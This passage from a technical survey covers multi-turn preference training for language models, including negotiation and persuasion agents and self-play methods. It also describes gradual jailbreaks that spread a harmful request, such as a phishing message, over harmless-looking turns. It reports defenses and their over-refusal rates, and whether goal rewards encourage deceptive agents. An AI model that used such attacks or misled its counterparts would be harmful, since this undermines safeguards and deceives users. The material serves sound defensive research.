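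*PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train a model to negotiate in job interviews and in a scenario where campers divide food, water and firewood. Before each reply, the model writes down the other side's emotion, its likely cause and one of 12 strategies, such as active listening. Training alternates between DPO and further fine-tuning on the model's own most confident outputs. Kajare and colleagues report better negotiation and more fitting emotional responses in automatic and human evaluations. However, ChatGPT wrote both sides of the training and test dialogues, so the results provide little evidence about bargaining with a real job candidate.

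Language models' main weakness in negotiation may not be understanding the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models information about their counterpart's preferences. The models represented these preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Preference pairs that reward attentive replies could therefore train a skill the models already have. The pairs would instead need to reward offers that trade something the model values little for something it values more.

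A program can compute the result of some negotiations, such as the profit from a sale. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used such a reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model, which earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The gains carried over to stronger counterparts not met in training and to hostile ones. This is better evidence of transfer than PRISMA provides, but it comes from online reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes earlier attempts to fine-tune negotiators as limited by small datasets, offline training or a single measure of success.

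For persuasion, *ToMAP* (2025) uses PPO and rewards each argument by how far it shifts another model's agreement with a claim. Its developers found it difficult to optimize several rounds together, so they measure the shift right after the next reply. An argument that makes a later one more persuasive therefore gets no credit for that effect.

DPO can also train the model being persuaded. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) builds preference pairs from three-turn dialogues in which someone tries to change a model's answer. One dataset rewards only resistance to false claims. A second also rewards accepting correct ones, because a model trained only to resist might also reject valid corrections.

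### When one model is teacher, partner and judge

SOTOPIA, the environment of social situations used to test SDPO, provides the best evidence on how far a model's judgments can mislead. The original paper, *SOTOPIA* (2023), identified 14 scenarios that were hard for every model tested, and later researchers have used them to compare training methods.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B by fine-tuning it on successful dialogues, first GPT-4's and then its own. GPT-4 generated the tasks, supplied the expert dialogues, selected the training examples and rated the results, while GPT-3.5 played the partner in testing. On the hard tasks, the trained model nearly matched GPT-4 in GPT-4's ratings (5.71 against 5.89 out of 10), but the gap was wider in human ratings (4.29 against 5.25).

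*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO and gives every turn its own reward. Given a complete dialogue, GPT-4o rates how much each turn contributed, from 0 to 1. The turn's reward is this rating multiplied by the dialogue's final score, so a turn rated 0.5 in a dialogue that scored 8 earns 4. The final method averages such rewards for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. A separate reward model then learns to predict a turn's reward from the history alone, which can average out some of the luck in single dialogues.

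On the hard tasks, training raised the model's score only when GPT-4o saw the whole dialogue while rating each turn. The score then rose from 6.76 for the fine-tuned starting point to 7.81. When GPT-4o rated turns without seeing the rest of the dialogue, the trained model scored 6.69. In a separate comparison that used only the goal score, the model scored 5.61 when every turn received the dialogue's full score and 7.21 when each turn received its own rating. These results come from GRPO, but they support the complaint that one verdict for a whole dialogue is too coarse.

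Yu and colleagues also tested the model with five partners and five judges, and it kept its advantage each time. With GPT-4o as the partner, for example, it scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. They take this as evidence that the model had not merely learned to exploit one partner or judge, but the human ratings complicate this conclusion. The table gives the difference in goal scores between pairs of models on the hard tasks.

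| Comparison | Difference according to GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Difference according to people |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π's best model minus GPT-4 | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| GRPO for goals alone minus SOTOPIA-π | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Full SOTOPIA-RL minus GRPO for goals alone | +0.60 | +0.09 |

Human raters confirmed all of the gain that the language-model judge found from rewarding individual turns for their contribution to the goal, but hardly any of the further gain from adding relationship and knowledge rewards. Switching to another language model as judge can't rule out this kind of error if the models have similar preferences, so human raters are still necessary even when several models agree.

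### Tests with people

Those raters judged dialogues between models. Fewer studies have people talk to the trained model themselves. Wu and colleagues asked 201 online workers to write a document over at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained model, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Of the CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and the work took 10.4% less time.

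With about 67 people per assistant, the standard error of the difference in "very good" ratings is between 8 and 9 points, so the 17.6-point lead is encouraging but not conclusive. No group used a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell from the study how much the look-ahead contributed. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information, which is consistent with its tendency to ask questions too often on Abg-CoQA.

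*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who has to persuade a resident to leave before a fire arrives. At every turn, a critic trained with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each choice, selects a persuasion strategy, and an existing model writes the message. In tests with simulated residents and with real people, this method led to more evacuations than an untrained language model or one that retrieved relevant text. It doesn't use DPO.

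The largest study of persuasion involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the study's training method as generating several replies and keeping the one that a trained judge rates highest. This method improves the choice of reply at each turn, but it doesn't test multi-turn DPO.

### Did the training make agents more manipulative?

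A reward for reaching a goal could encourage deception because, as Yu and colleagues note, a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. The final version of their reward leaves out SOTOPIA's separate score for following social rules, so such a claim would be rewarded unless it harmed the relationship or the exchange of knowledge. They report that the trained model remained safe in additional tests, but they didn't count false or misleading statements in their main experiments.

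Wang and colleagues looked for side effects in a single scenario where one character wants to injure someone and the other tries to prevent it. In nine dialogues per model, they counted how often the first character expressed an intention to carry out the plan and how many toxic words it used.

| Model playing the would-be attacker | Intention to injure | Toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 100% | 3.6 |
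| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 100% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4 | 100% | 7.5 |
| Both, in sequence | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their training improved safety. This holds for the best model, but the other two used more toxic words than the untrained one. The untrained model took a full part in only 22% of the dialogues, so it had fewer chances to write anything offensive. In separate human ratings on the hard tasks, the best model followed social rules better than before, and its score for keeping secrets didn't change. Neither rating measures whether it misled its partner.

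DPO can also make a model too accommodating. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) examines counsellor models trained to respond when clients argue against changing a habit. The preferred replies respect the client's view without abandoning the goal, while the rejected replies give in, confront the client, or are a mix of the two. The study found that this training can make the models more attuned to the client but less persistent about the change the client came to make. Pairs that reject only confrontation don't directly penalise giving in, so developers need examples of both failures and a separate measure of each.

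## Can multi-turn preference data protect a model against gradual jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to help with something its safety training should make it refuse. In a gradual jailbreak, the user spreads a harmful request over several turns that each look harmless. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The model complied with 3% of them when asked directly and with 36% under the paper's strongest multi-turn attack.

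Safety training on single prompts can miss gradual jailbreaks even when its loss is very low. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have the same preference loss on a fixed set of pairs while one fails at every turn of a dialogue and the other never fails. Even a 2% chance of failing at each turn becomes a 33% chance of failing at least once over twenty turns. The proof applies to any finite set of training contexts, so multi-turn pairs don't remove the problem, although they can cover more of the dialogue histories that an attacker might create.

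### How defensive pairs are built

Suppose a conversation about email security gradually leads to a request for a message that would trick a particular employee into revealing a password. In the preferred reply, the model recognizes where the conversation is heading, declines to write the message, and offers help with spotting such messages, while in the rejected reply it writes the message. Both replies follow the same conversation history, so the ordinary DPO loss applies.

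If the preferred reply is a refusal in every pair, the model can lower its loss by refusing more often after any conversation on a sensitive subject. The dataset therefore also needs harmless conversations that resemble the attacks, such as an instructor asking similar questions to prepare a security course. In these pairs, the helpful reply should be preferred over the refusal.

### Which turn should carry the refusal?

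The simplest choice is to train on the turn where the harmful request becomes explicit. Yan and colleagues' method, MUSE-D, also trains on earlier turns. It uses tree search to simulate many attacks on Llama-3-8B and records how often the attacks that pass through each turn succeed. If that success rate exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites its reply at that turn to be safer, and the rewrite becomes the preferred reply even if the original wasn't harmful in itself.

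Standard DPO reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B from 36.0% to 3.5%, which left little room for improvement. MUSE-D, which also trains on earlier turns, reduced it to 1.5%. The earlier turns helped Qwen2.5-7B more. Another attack, ActorAttack, succeeded against it 57.0% of the time before training, 38.5% after standard DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. But the strongest attack still succeeded against Qwen 47.5% of the time after MUSE-D, perhaps because all the training dialogues came from attacks on Llama.

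Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests changed little. On the conversation test MT-Bench, MUSE-D scored lower than standard DPO with all three models, and Llama-3-8B fell from 7.14 to 6.71. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, the main risk of intervening early. The search contains only attackers, so its risk score is the chance that an attack succeeds after a given turn, not the chance that a user who reaches that turn is an attacker. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach the same question, ten are attacks, and half of those would succeed. The search would score that turn at 50%. Refusing there would prevent five harmful answers but turn away 990 harmless users.

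A model can also respond in stages. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated method with the same name, trains a model to weigh a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation before each reply, then answer, engage cautiously or decline. Under attack, the model answered normally in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns.

### Red Queen Guard

In *Red Queen* (2024), Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues built 56,000 attack dialogues by combining 40 scripted scenarios with 1,400 harmful aims. To create a defence, Red Queen Guard, they selected 11,200 dialogues in which a model had complied. They paired the harmful replies, marked as rejected, with safe replies written by Llama-3.1-405B, marked as preferred, and used DPO to train three Llama 3.1 models on the pairs.

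The attack's success rate fell from 19.8% to 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 37.9% to 1.3% for the 70B model and from 50.2% to 0.1% for the 405B model. (The 8B starting figure matches the one given elsewhere in the paper for the older Llama-3-8B, so that comparison may mix two versions.) Scores changed by at most 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by between −1.8 and +1.9 points on AlpacaEval. The evaluation doesn't include a test of harmless requests.

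The 5,539 test dialogues did not appear in training, but they came from the same 40 scenarios, so a model could do well on them by recognizing the scripts. The defence also weakened when Jiang and colleagues added 11,500 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset to the training data. The attack then succeeded against the 70B model 26.0% of the time, up from 1.3%. They blame inconsistent judgments in the added data and a conflict between the two datasets' goals. Developers normally mix safety pairs into a much larger preference dataset, so the result with Red Queen Guard alone may be hard to reproduce in practice.

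### Training against a changing attacker

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for multi-turn safety alignment, replaces fixed scripts with an attacker model that improves alongside the defender. Their conversations last up to five turns. Each of three rounds uses 600 harmful aims and 1,000 harmless prompts, drawn from pools of 2,073 and 3,000 respectively. As in REFUEL, the method then takes alternative replies to the same turn and continues the conversation from each one to the end, and a reward model scores the results for safety and helpfulness.

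The defender also learns with REFUEL's squared-error loss, while DPO trains only the attacker. In a chart comparing defender training methods, this loss has higher win rates for safety and helpfulness than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or IPO (a DPO variant).

| Measure | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of MTSA's final attacker, % | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
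| Harmful replies on CoSafe (multi-turn), % | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |

Safety improved with little loss of general ability. However, Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst rating, 5 out of 5, so a reply rated 4 can contain explicitly prohibited content and still count as a successful defence.

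The effect on harmless requests is unclear. The paper's results table shows Zephyr's wrong refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1% on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. But the paper's text reports a 5.62% increase in the rate of wrong refusals.

### Does DPO add anything to the data?

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairly direct comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers used 1,680 safe multi-turn dialogues from the SafeMTData dataset for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, they added harmful replies as the rejected responses. The table shows their average results, in percent, across three multi-turn attacks and across four tests of harmless requests.

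| Model | Attack success: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | Harmless requests refused: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 37.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.2 | 46.7 | 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 12.1 | 45.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 | 26.0 | 43.8 | 4.8 | 47.2 | 7.9 |

Fine-tuning blocked more attacks than DPO with every model, even though DPO also had the harmful replies to learn from. But DPO refused fewer harmless requests and did less damage to coding ability. It lowered scores on the HumanEval coding test by at most 1.2 points, while fine-tuning lowered them by between 4 and 7 points for three of the models.

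This doesn't show that DPO is better at telling attacks from harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues tracked Llama-3-8B during training, attack success fell as refusals of harmless requests rose. DPO may simply have changed the models less, especially Qwen2.5-14B, where most attacks still worked. A fairer test would compare the two methods at points in training where they refuse the same share of harmless requests.

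In another experiment, Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal representations instead of using DPO. Adding multi-turn attack data to single-turn safety data reduced ActorAttack's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 63.0% to 15.5%, but raised wrong refusals on PHTest, a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, from 14.7% to 43.7%. Adding 500 harmless look-alikes lowered wrong refusals to 25.0% without making the attack more successful.

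The look-alikes hardly helped on the two tests with handwritten questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model generated both the look-alikes and the questions in the tests where they helped. Using many more look-alikes reduced wrong refusals further but made attacks much more successful.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Jiang and colleagues tested their defence only on their own attack. Miah and colleagues later tested a version of Red Queen Guard on Llama-3.1-8B against seven other attacks. They ran the same tests on X-Guard, which uses supervised fine-tuning on different multi-turn attacks, and STAIR, which combines fine-tuning with step-level DPO on reasoning about single prompts. They trained their own model on 4,000 attack dialogues, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones that resemble attacks, first with fine-tuning and then with a variant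 of GRPO. The attack dialogues came from five of the seven attacks. The next table separates these five from the other two and gives averages in percent.

| Defence | Success of the five attacks | Success of the other two | Harmless requests answered: PHTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 64.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| X-Guard | 50.0 | 30.4 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| Red Queen Guard | 37.3 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 86.4 |
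| STAIR | 35.2 | 22.1 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| Miah and colleagues, fine-tuned | 27.8 | 32.1 | 85.8 | 94.4 |
| Miah and colleagues, with GRPO | 12.5 | 19.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

Red Queen Guard roughly halved the success rate of unfamiliar attacks, so the model learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. But unfamiliar attacks still succeeded about 37% of the time on average, compared with the 1% that Jiang and colleagues found on their own attack, and one of them, ICON, succeeded 80.0% of the time. The defence also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, which the original tests could not detect.

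The GRPO-trained model beats STAIR by a wide margin on the attacks it trained on, but by only 2.5 points on the other two. Its advantage is clearer on harmless requests, which it answers almost as often as the untrained model does, while STAIR answers fewer than half of those in PHTest. The GRPO stage included the look-alikes, which may explain part of this advantage. The model's general-ability scores changed little, apart from a gain on one reasoning test.

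MTSA also helped against unfamiliar attacks. On Zephyr, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and the Red Queen attack's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. These attacks may not have been entirely new to the model, because Guo and colleagues based their attacker's strategies on existing multi-turn methods.

Li and colleagues give conditions under which training on single-turn examples can protect a whole dialogue. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe replies is

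$$\text{risk} \le \Big(1 - \rho\,\big(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\big)\Big)\, B + L$$

Here $B$ is the original model's total probability of unsafe tokens in the situations that the trained model meets. Training examples with the same harmful intent cover a share $\rho$ of that total, and training reduced the unsafe probability in those examples by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. The mismatch between an example and the real situation is $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is any increase in unsafe probability in situations the examples don't cover. If $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 2$ and $L = 0$, the bound is about half of $B$ when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and no lower than $B$ when $\varepsilon = 1$. An attacker who finds unfamiliar conversation histories reduces $\rho$ or increases $\varepsilon$, so the bound can't guarantee safety against new attacks.

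Their method uses single-turn pairs with its own token-level loss instead of DPO. They report that average attack success across five models and seven multi-turn attacks fell from 52.8% to 29.0%, and that scores on two general-ability tests dropped by at most 1.23 points.

### Longer dialogues and attackers who adapt

The published tests provide little evidence on whether a trained defender resists jailbreaks in dialogues much longer than those in its training data. Red Queen's multi-turn scripts have three to five turns, the same lengths as in training. Guo and colleagues let their attacker continue for eight turns, but they were testing the attacker rather than the trained defender. The attacker became less effective after the third turn because it couldn't plan that far ahead.

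The Red Queen tests also replay a fixed script, so the attacker can't change tactics after a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which rewards a model for correctly classifying the conversation as safe or harmful, uses replayed attacks too and acknowledges adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

Miah and colleagues used attackers that respond to the model or try again, and measured how much effort each successful attack took. Red Queen Guard raised that effort by a factor of between 1.1 and 5.2, depending on the attack. Their own model raised it by a factor of 3.1 to 122, but the highest figure is based on only two successes in 120 cases. A single-prompt attack still succeeded against their model within three attempts for 11.7% of the harmful aims and within ten attempts for 38.3%.

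Defending against an attacker who knows how the defence works is harder. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker could design prompts to avoid the warning signs their model detects, but they didn't test this. An attacker with access to a model's weights might also tamper with the refusal mechanism directly. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. No method stopped refusals from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing small, targeted corrections.

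MTSA comes closest to testing a defender against an adaptive attacker, because its attacker learns from conversations with the defender. But both models update at the end of each round, so the final attacker has trained only against earlier versions of the defender. A stricter test would freeze the final defender and keep training the attacker until its success rate stopped rising.

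## How do online methods learn from comparisons of whole conversations without a reward score?

MTSA's attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. A model can also improve by competing with a copy of itself, while a judge decides which copy held the better conversation. This training doesn't need a reward score, so it can handle preferences that no score could produce.

### When no score fits

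Suppose a tutoring model can teach a topic through a lecture (A), a discussion (B) or a hands-on activity (C). A third of the raters rank the lessons A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Such preferences are called intransitive. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) write that preferences averaged over a population are usually intransitive. They cite a psychology article from 1969 and a mathematical games column from 1970, so it remains open how common such cycles are in judgments of chatbots.

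Suppose each lesson wins 70% of its comparisons with the next one in the cycle. To match this, the Bradley-Terry model must score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. These gaps add up to 2.54, but score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair.

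The scores depend on how often the model that generated the data chose each lesson. Suppose it chose B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, and the developers paired its lessons at random. The best-fitting scores then put A 0.65 above C, although C wins 70% of their comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would train the model to choose A about 90% of the time, and a model that always chose C would beat the trained model 66% of the time. If the developers then collected new pairs from the trained model, C would get the highest score.

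A natural target in this situation is a policy that no other policy beats on average. With $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a conversation by $\pi$ beats one by $\pi'$, it is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Here both players use the same policy. Choosing each lesson a third of the time wins 50% of comparisons against any opponent, while any other mixture loses more than half its comparisons to some opponent. For example, a model that chose A half the time and B and C a quarter each would lose 55% of comparisons to one that always chose C. The equilibrium doesn't settle the raters' disagreement, because a student who prefers discussions still gets one only a third of the time unless the model learns of the preference and adapts.

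### Scoring a turn by its chance of winning

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, introduced multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which applies this idea to conversations. The judge compares only finished conversations that began with the same prompt.

MTPO keeps the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy and charges it to both players:

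$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL terms compare distributions over whole trajectories, which is the same as adding up the divergences at every turn. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. (Shani and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $\beta$.)

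To train individual turns, they define a Q-value based on preferences:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{i=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big) \;\Big|\; s_h, a_h\Big)$$

This is the chance that the conversation, once $\pi$ has finished it, beats one by $\pi'$, minus the remaining penalties. The conversation by $\pi'$ starts from the first prompt and may never pass through $s_h$.

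In the Lisbon dialogue, suppose every choice is equally likely at first and a Bradley-Terry judge compares each finished dialogue with a random dialogue from the same model. The plan worth 3, which requires asking, wins 82% of the time, the plan worth 1 wins 52%, and a plan worth 0 wins 33%. The Q-value is therefore 0.58 for asking, the average of 0.82 and 0.33, and 0.42 for guessing.

### Why local updates are enough

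While the opponent stays fixed, its conversations matter only through one number for each finished dialogue, the chance of beating that opponent. MTPO can treat this number as an ordinary reward for the current round. If $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is any other, then, leaving out the penalties,

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{\text{new}} \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{2} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{a} \big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_h) - \pi_t(a \mid s_h)\big)\, Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s_h,a)\Big)$$

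Each term in the sum over turns is the gain from choosing differently in one state. If the new policy shifts probability towards turns with higher Q-values in every state, none of these gains is negative, so the new policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the old one.

MTPO can rank two replies differently from a direct comparison of continuations that share a history. Suppose one reply turns a lesson into a lecture and another turns it into a discussion. The lecture wins 70% of direct comparisons with the discussion. But if most of the model's other lessons are hands-on activities, the discussion wins 70% of the time against those and the lecture only 30%. MTPO favours the discussion because it compares each with the model's other lessons.

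The update uses mirror descent, a method that weighs the expected gain from a change against the distance from the current policy. In every state,

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. With $\eta_t = 1$, the first update in the Lisbon dialogue raises the probability of asking from 50% to 54%, and the probability of the better plan after asking from 50% to 62%. The new model beats the old one in 54% of comparisons. In the next round, the difference in winning chances between asking and guessing grows from 0.15 to 0.21, because the model now makes better use of the traveller's answer.

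### What the convergence theorem promises

Self-play can go round in circles. A model that mostly gives lectures learns to switch to activities, then to discussions, and then back to lectures. The pull towards the reference policy dampens this movement. With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, Shani and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\, H\, Q_{\max}^2}{\beta^2\,(t+1)}$$

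where $Q_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the Q-values. The proof relies on the fact that the equilibrium policy, penalties included, never does worse than even against the current policy, so each update brings the two closer, apart from an error that shrinks with the step size. The result applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to average over earlier ones. It also allows random user replies.

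However, the constant is large: with ten turns, $\beta = 0.01$ (one of the values tried) and $Q_{\max} = 1$, the right-hand side is 3.2 million divided by $t+1$. Another result in the paper implies that even the untrained reference policy is at most $1/(2\beta) = 50$ away from the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't improve on that bound until about 64,000 updates, and the experiments ran for 50,000 steps. It also assumes exact Q-values and a separate update for every state.

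The version for language models approximates this. For each prompt, the current policy generates two conversations, and a preference model estimates the chance that one beats the other. A value network, or critic, predicts the value of the state before each turn. Training then raises the probability of turns that did better than the critic predicted. Shani and colleagues leave out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, arguing that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is enough for stability. They also test a variant, MTPO-τ, in which both players use a mixture of the current and reference policies.

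### Teaching a simulated student

Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student. The student learns best in a particular way, such as through stories or class discussions, but the teacher doesn't know which way at first. Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons, and the researchers trained small T5 models on them to play the two roles. Gemini Ultra also chose the better of two lessons, based on qualities such as clear explanations and encouragement to ask questions.

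The single-turn baselines used two kinds of label. For the "reward" labels, the judge read two replies to the same conversation history and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. For the "value" labels, the model continued the conversation from both replies and the judge compared the finished lessons. The baselines applied RLHF and Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO extends, to each kind of label. Multi-turn RLHF used the same optimization as MTPO but maximized a fixed Bradley-Terry reward.

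The table gives win rates in percent, with a Flan-T5 model as judge, averaged over three training runs of each method.

| Training | Against the fine-tuned start | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn reward labels, RLHF | 83.6 | 39.9 |
| Single-turn reward labels, Nash-MD | 65.3 | 32.8 |
| Single-turn value labels, RLHF | 80.3 | 40.8 |
| Single-turn value labels, Nash-MD | 67.6 | 45.0 |
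| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | – |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 58.8 |

MTPO did best by both measures. Multi-turn RLHF beat the single-turn methods directly, but two of them had higher win rates against the starting model, so the case for it is less clear. With Gemini Ultra as judge, MTPO-τ's lead over multi-turn RLHF was much larger. It won 71.2% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters and 86.1% when they had 3 billion. Gemini Ultra had also provided the training preferences, so these figures measure how well the models learned to match them. The paper treats that as the goal, but the figures don't show whether real students would learn more.

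These results don't show that intransitive preferences caused the improvement. The full table of comparisons contains no cycle, because the methods can be ranked so that each beats every one below it. There could still be cycles among individual lessons, but the results can be explained without them.

The second environment, Car Dealer, provides more evidence against that explanation. A model tries to sell a car at the highest price, so the price serves as an explicit reward. Shani and colleagues turned prices into preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. When the judge had direct access to prices, MTPO's average reward was 57.1, compared with 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the prices themselves. The paper describes the two as equally good, although the 95% intervals (±0.2 and ±0.3) don't overlap. When both methods had to learn a model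 of the judge from recorded comparisons, MTPO averaged 58.6 and RLHF 53.2.

MTPO had an advantage over RLHF even where a reward score fitted perfectly. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalize better than a reward model. They did not test DPO in either environment.

### A preference at every turn

Wu and colleagues let the judge compare the two conversations after every turn, and each player tries to maximize the sum of its chances of winning these comparisons. This is a Markov game, a game over several steps in which the players' choices affect the states that follow. Each player sees only its own conversation.

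Judging more often gives more feedback but also changes the goal. Suppose that asking about children leads to the better finished dialogue 65% of the time. If the judge prefers the question to an immediate guess 40% of the time, the two win rates add up to 1.05 for asking and 0.95 for guessing, so the model should ask. If the judge prefers the question only 30% of the time, the totals are reversed and the model should guess, even though asking still leads to the better dialogue more often.

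The first algorithm, multi-step preference optimization (MPO), makes much the same update as MTPO without the pull towards the original reference. Its guarantee applies to an average of the policies from all rounds. The second, optimistic MPO (OMPO), tries to anticipate the opponent's next move. For a single turn, its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\eta\,\big(2\,\mathcal{P}(a \succ \pi_t) - \mathcal{P}(a \succ \pi_{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

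If a reply's chance of winning has risen from 42% to 45%, OMPO updates as if it were already 48%. This reduces the circling because each update is based on a prediction of the opponent's next strategy instead of its past one.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any opponent could gain against the final policy. The number of updates needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for MPO and $1/\varepsilon$ for OMPO, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many updates with MPO but ten times as many with OMPO. Wu and colleagues tested both methods in ten randomly generated grid worlds, where they could compute the Q-values exactly. OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

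For language models, these methods fit the log-ratio of each reply to its estimated Q-value by minimizing the squared error. The normalizing term reappears because the regression uses single replies. The methods replace its logarithm with the value it would have if every remaining comparison were a tie. This approximation is good for small steps because a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself on average.

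The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o mini rated every turn from 1 to 10, and the model averaged 6.22 before training with these methods. SPPO is an earlier single-turn method that regresses on win rates, and Step-DPO applies the DPO loss to replies with the same history.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
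| DPO, whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO, whole conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

Optimism made almost no difference here, unlike in the grid worlds, perhaps because three rounds are too few for circling to matter. MPO's lead over Step-DPO is more informative because both methods compared five replies to the same history. Step-DPO used only the best and worst replies, while MPO used the win rates.

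However, the experiment provides little evidence about planning ahead. To save computation, Wu and colleagues estimated each Q-value by comparing only the current replies. Including the rest of the conversation helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third. The benchmark also rates each turn separately, which suits single-turn training. This may be why whole-conversation training did worse here but better in Education Dialogue.

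In a separate test on mathematics, OMPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 57.9% on MATH. Step-DPO reached 86.8% on GSM8K and 58.4% on MATH, but it used GPT-4 to locate the first wrong step in each solution, while OMPO needed only a preference model that compares answers.

### Rankings and tournaments

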